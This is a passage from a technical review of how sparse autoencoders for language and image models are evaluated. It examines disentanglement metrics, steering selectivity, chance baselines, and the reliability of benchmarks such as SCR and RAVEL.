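- The strongest correlations may have been weaker than their labels suggest. According to the paper's appendix, sentiment stayed evenly distributed outside the science domain. If the four domains are equally common, the correlation can't then exceed 0.58, even if every science sentence is positive. Either the higher levels measure something else or the sampling differed from this description.
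- The SSAEs did not get the sparse differences that their theory assumes. Training paired sentences at random, and two random sentences differ in 2.4 of the four concepts on average.
- The SSAEs used each model's last layer and the other SAEs used a middle layer. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that the other types tended to do worse on the last layer.
- The ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse. About half their features were on for a typical input, compared with under 3% for Top-K, so their results may not apply to better-tuned ReLU SAEs.

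The DCI scores help explain why the SAEs had a lower MCC than the probes. DCI-D, informativeness and explicitness (here, how simple a probe can be and still recover the concepts) were high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. Most features responded to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes restricted to a limited number of features generally improved until they could use about ten, and those on ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50.

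Some caution about the high DCI-D is also reasonable, because extra codes raised DCI-D for a linear mixture in the tests by Joshi and colleagues. These SAEs have far more features per concept than those tests had codes per factor. But the models' original hidden states also have far more coordinates than there are concepts, and they scored lower, so the number of features alone probably doesn't explain the result.

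### Steering one feature moves other concepts

High DCI-D suggests that changing a feature should change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by setting the best feature for each concept value to five times its highest training activation. They fed the altered hidden state through the rest of the model and used probes on the last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed.

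Selectivity compares the effect on the target with the effects on other concepts:

selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |changes in values of other concepts|

Independence instead compares the effects of different features on a single target concept. It divides the effect of the target's own feature by the summed effects of the features for other concepts. The table gives the average for each type of SAE, with the highest individual score in brackets.

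| SAE | Training correlation | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.24 (0.49) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.23 (0.62) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.43 (0.65) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.76 (1.25) |
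| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.72 (1.21) |

The paper's description of selectivity doesn't match its formulas. It describes selectivity as the target's effect divided by the sum of its whole row, which could never exceed 1. The formulas leave the target out of the denominator, so scores can exceed 1, as several in the table do. A selectivity of 1 means that the target moved as much as all the values of other concepts combined. For a single feature with a selectivity of 0.25, the lowest average in the table, 20% of the total movement would be in the target. At 0.84, the highest average, the share would be 46%.

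These scores make steering look a little worse than it is, because the denominator adds up the changes in seven to nine other values. If steering moved every value equally, selectivity would be 0.11 to 0.14. At 0.25, the target moves about twice as much as a typical other value, which is far from the clean control that the DCI scores suggest.

The correlation in the SAE's training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. When it increased from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two, possibly because the language models were the same throughout. They learned from ordinary text, where many concepts are correlated, and changing the SAE's training data does not change how they use a direction later on.

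Another possibility is that a feature detects one concept but adds several. DCI-D depends on when a feature fires, while steering depends on the direction it adds. Absorption produces this mismatch, because the "short" feature fires only on "short" but also adds "starts with S". Choosing features by their estimated effect on the output instead of their correlation with the input made the effects much larger but slightly reduced selectivity.

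Some of the apparent side effects could also come from the probes. Mueller and colleagues trained them on uncorrelated data and checked that each performed at chance on the other concepts. But Klein's experiments, described in the previous section, show that accurate probes can respond to a second concept, sometimes even after training on balanced data. Setting a feature to five times its maximum may also produce hidden states unlike any the probes were trained on.

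Finally, Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.98 and 1. As they point out, this is not evidence of selectivity, because two features that each raise both sentiment and "science" can have perfectly additive effects.

### More features than test examples

SAEs often have more features than a test set has examples, so chance matches are especially concerning. An SAE with 65,536 features tested on 1,007 sentences has about 65 times as many features as examples, far above the ratio at which Joshi and colleagues consider MCC unreliable.

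The risk depends on how MCC is computed. If each concept is compared with one feature at a time, the preprint's formula for random codes gives a baseline of only 0.15 for this SAE. But the preprint also reports an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many codes as samples, which is hard to reconcile with such a comparison. The theoretical value listed beside it implies ten codes and 20 samples, and the best of ten random correlations then averages only about 0.43.

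The preprint's noise scores are about 0.3, 0.5, 0.83 and 0.95 when the ratio of codes to samples is 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They are closer to the square root of the ratio (0.32, 0.45, 0.71 and 1), which is roughly the correlation a regression on all the codes would reach on its training data. The implementation may therefore have combined codes before matching them. With more codes than samples, such a regression can fit any labels perfectly, so noise would get an MCC of 1.

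Sparse features can also exceed the 0.15 baseline by chance. Suppose a concept occurs in ten of the 1,007 sentences, and a meaningless feature fires on only one sentence, which happens to be one of those ten. The correlation between the feature and the concept is then 0.31. Among thousands of features that each fire on one random sentence, some will almost certainly do this. A null baseline should therefore be as sparse as the real features, which can be done by keeping the features and shuffling the labels among the test sentences.

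Mueller and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing features on the training data and scoring them on separate sentences. A meaningless feature then has an expected correlation of zero, give or take about 0.03, regardless of how many features they chose from.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for image models. They matched each labelled attribute to a small group of features, which suits concepts spread over several features, and subtracted the score of an untrained SAE from that of the trained one. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features turned on or off accordingly.

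Larger SAEs matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the image pairs. Perhaps some of their features responded to things that usually accompany an attribute, or to only some forms of it. Because a better match with the labels did not mean that the features responded better to the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues recommend SAEs of moderate size.

R² is not a safe alternative for long feature vectors. When Joshi and colleagues added codes that were nonlinear functions of several factors, R² collapsed. This result supports their summary table, which marks R² as failing with extra codes, but contradicts a caption in the same preprint that describes it as robust to them.

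Extra codes cannot lower the best possible R², because a regression can give them zero weight. The collapse was therefore probably an estimation problem, which larger samples or stronger regularisation might reduce. The main metrics all stayed stable only when the extra codes were rescaled copies of single factors, which SAE features rarely are.

### Removing a spurious correlation

SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a test for correlated concepts called spurious correlation removal (SCR). It trains a probe to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender coincide, for example because every doctor is a man, so the probe can rely on gender. The test then turns off the N SAE features most strongly associated with gender and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. If the SAE separates the two concepts, the probe should stop relying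 on gender but still recognise professions.

The idea is sensible, but the scores are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With N = 10, the average score was 0.17, and two runs would have to differ by at least 0.03 to indicate a real difference. With N = 500, the average was 0.35 and the threshold was 0.09. Many proposed improvements to SAEs are too small to distinguish from that noise.

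More seriously, scores can fall during training. They did with N = 500, which made an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. Even with N = 10, they fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison.

Chanin also tested SCR on artificial hidden states made from 16,384 known directions, where it is possible to measure how well an SAE recovered them. The rank correlation between the SCR score and the true quality of 35 trained SAEs was 0.65 with N = 10, −0.15 with N = 100 and −0.64 with N = 500. A perfect SAE, built from the known directions, scored lower than 11 of the trained ones even with N = 10.

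One possible reason is that the same number of features, N, is turned off in every SAE. A perfect SAE might need only one feature for gender, so turning off ten would also remove nine that represent something else. An SAE that spreads gender over ten features could have all ten turned off without losing anything unrelated. This would also explain why good SAEs look worse as N increases.

Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and targeted probe perturbation, a related test of whether turning off the features for one class leaves probes for similar classes intact. The most reliable test in the audit trains probes on a few features at a time across 113 datasets. But it measures how well features predict a concept, and a feature for one concept can predict another if the two are correlated.

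RAVEL is closer to what is needed. It uses SAE features to change one attribute of an entity and checks whether the model's other answers about that entity stay the same. Its disentanglement score varied little between random seeds and was one of the few that detected real differences between similar SAEs. But RAVEL requires a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known directions.
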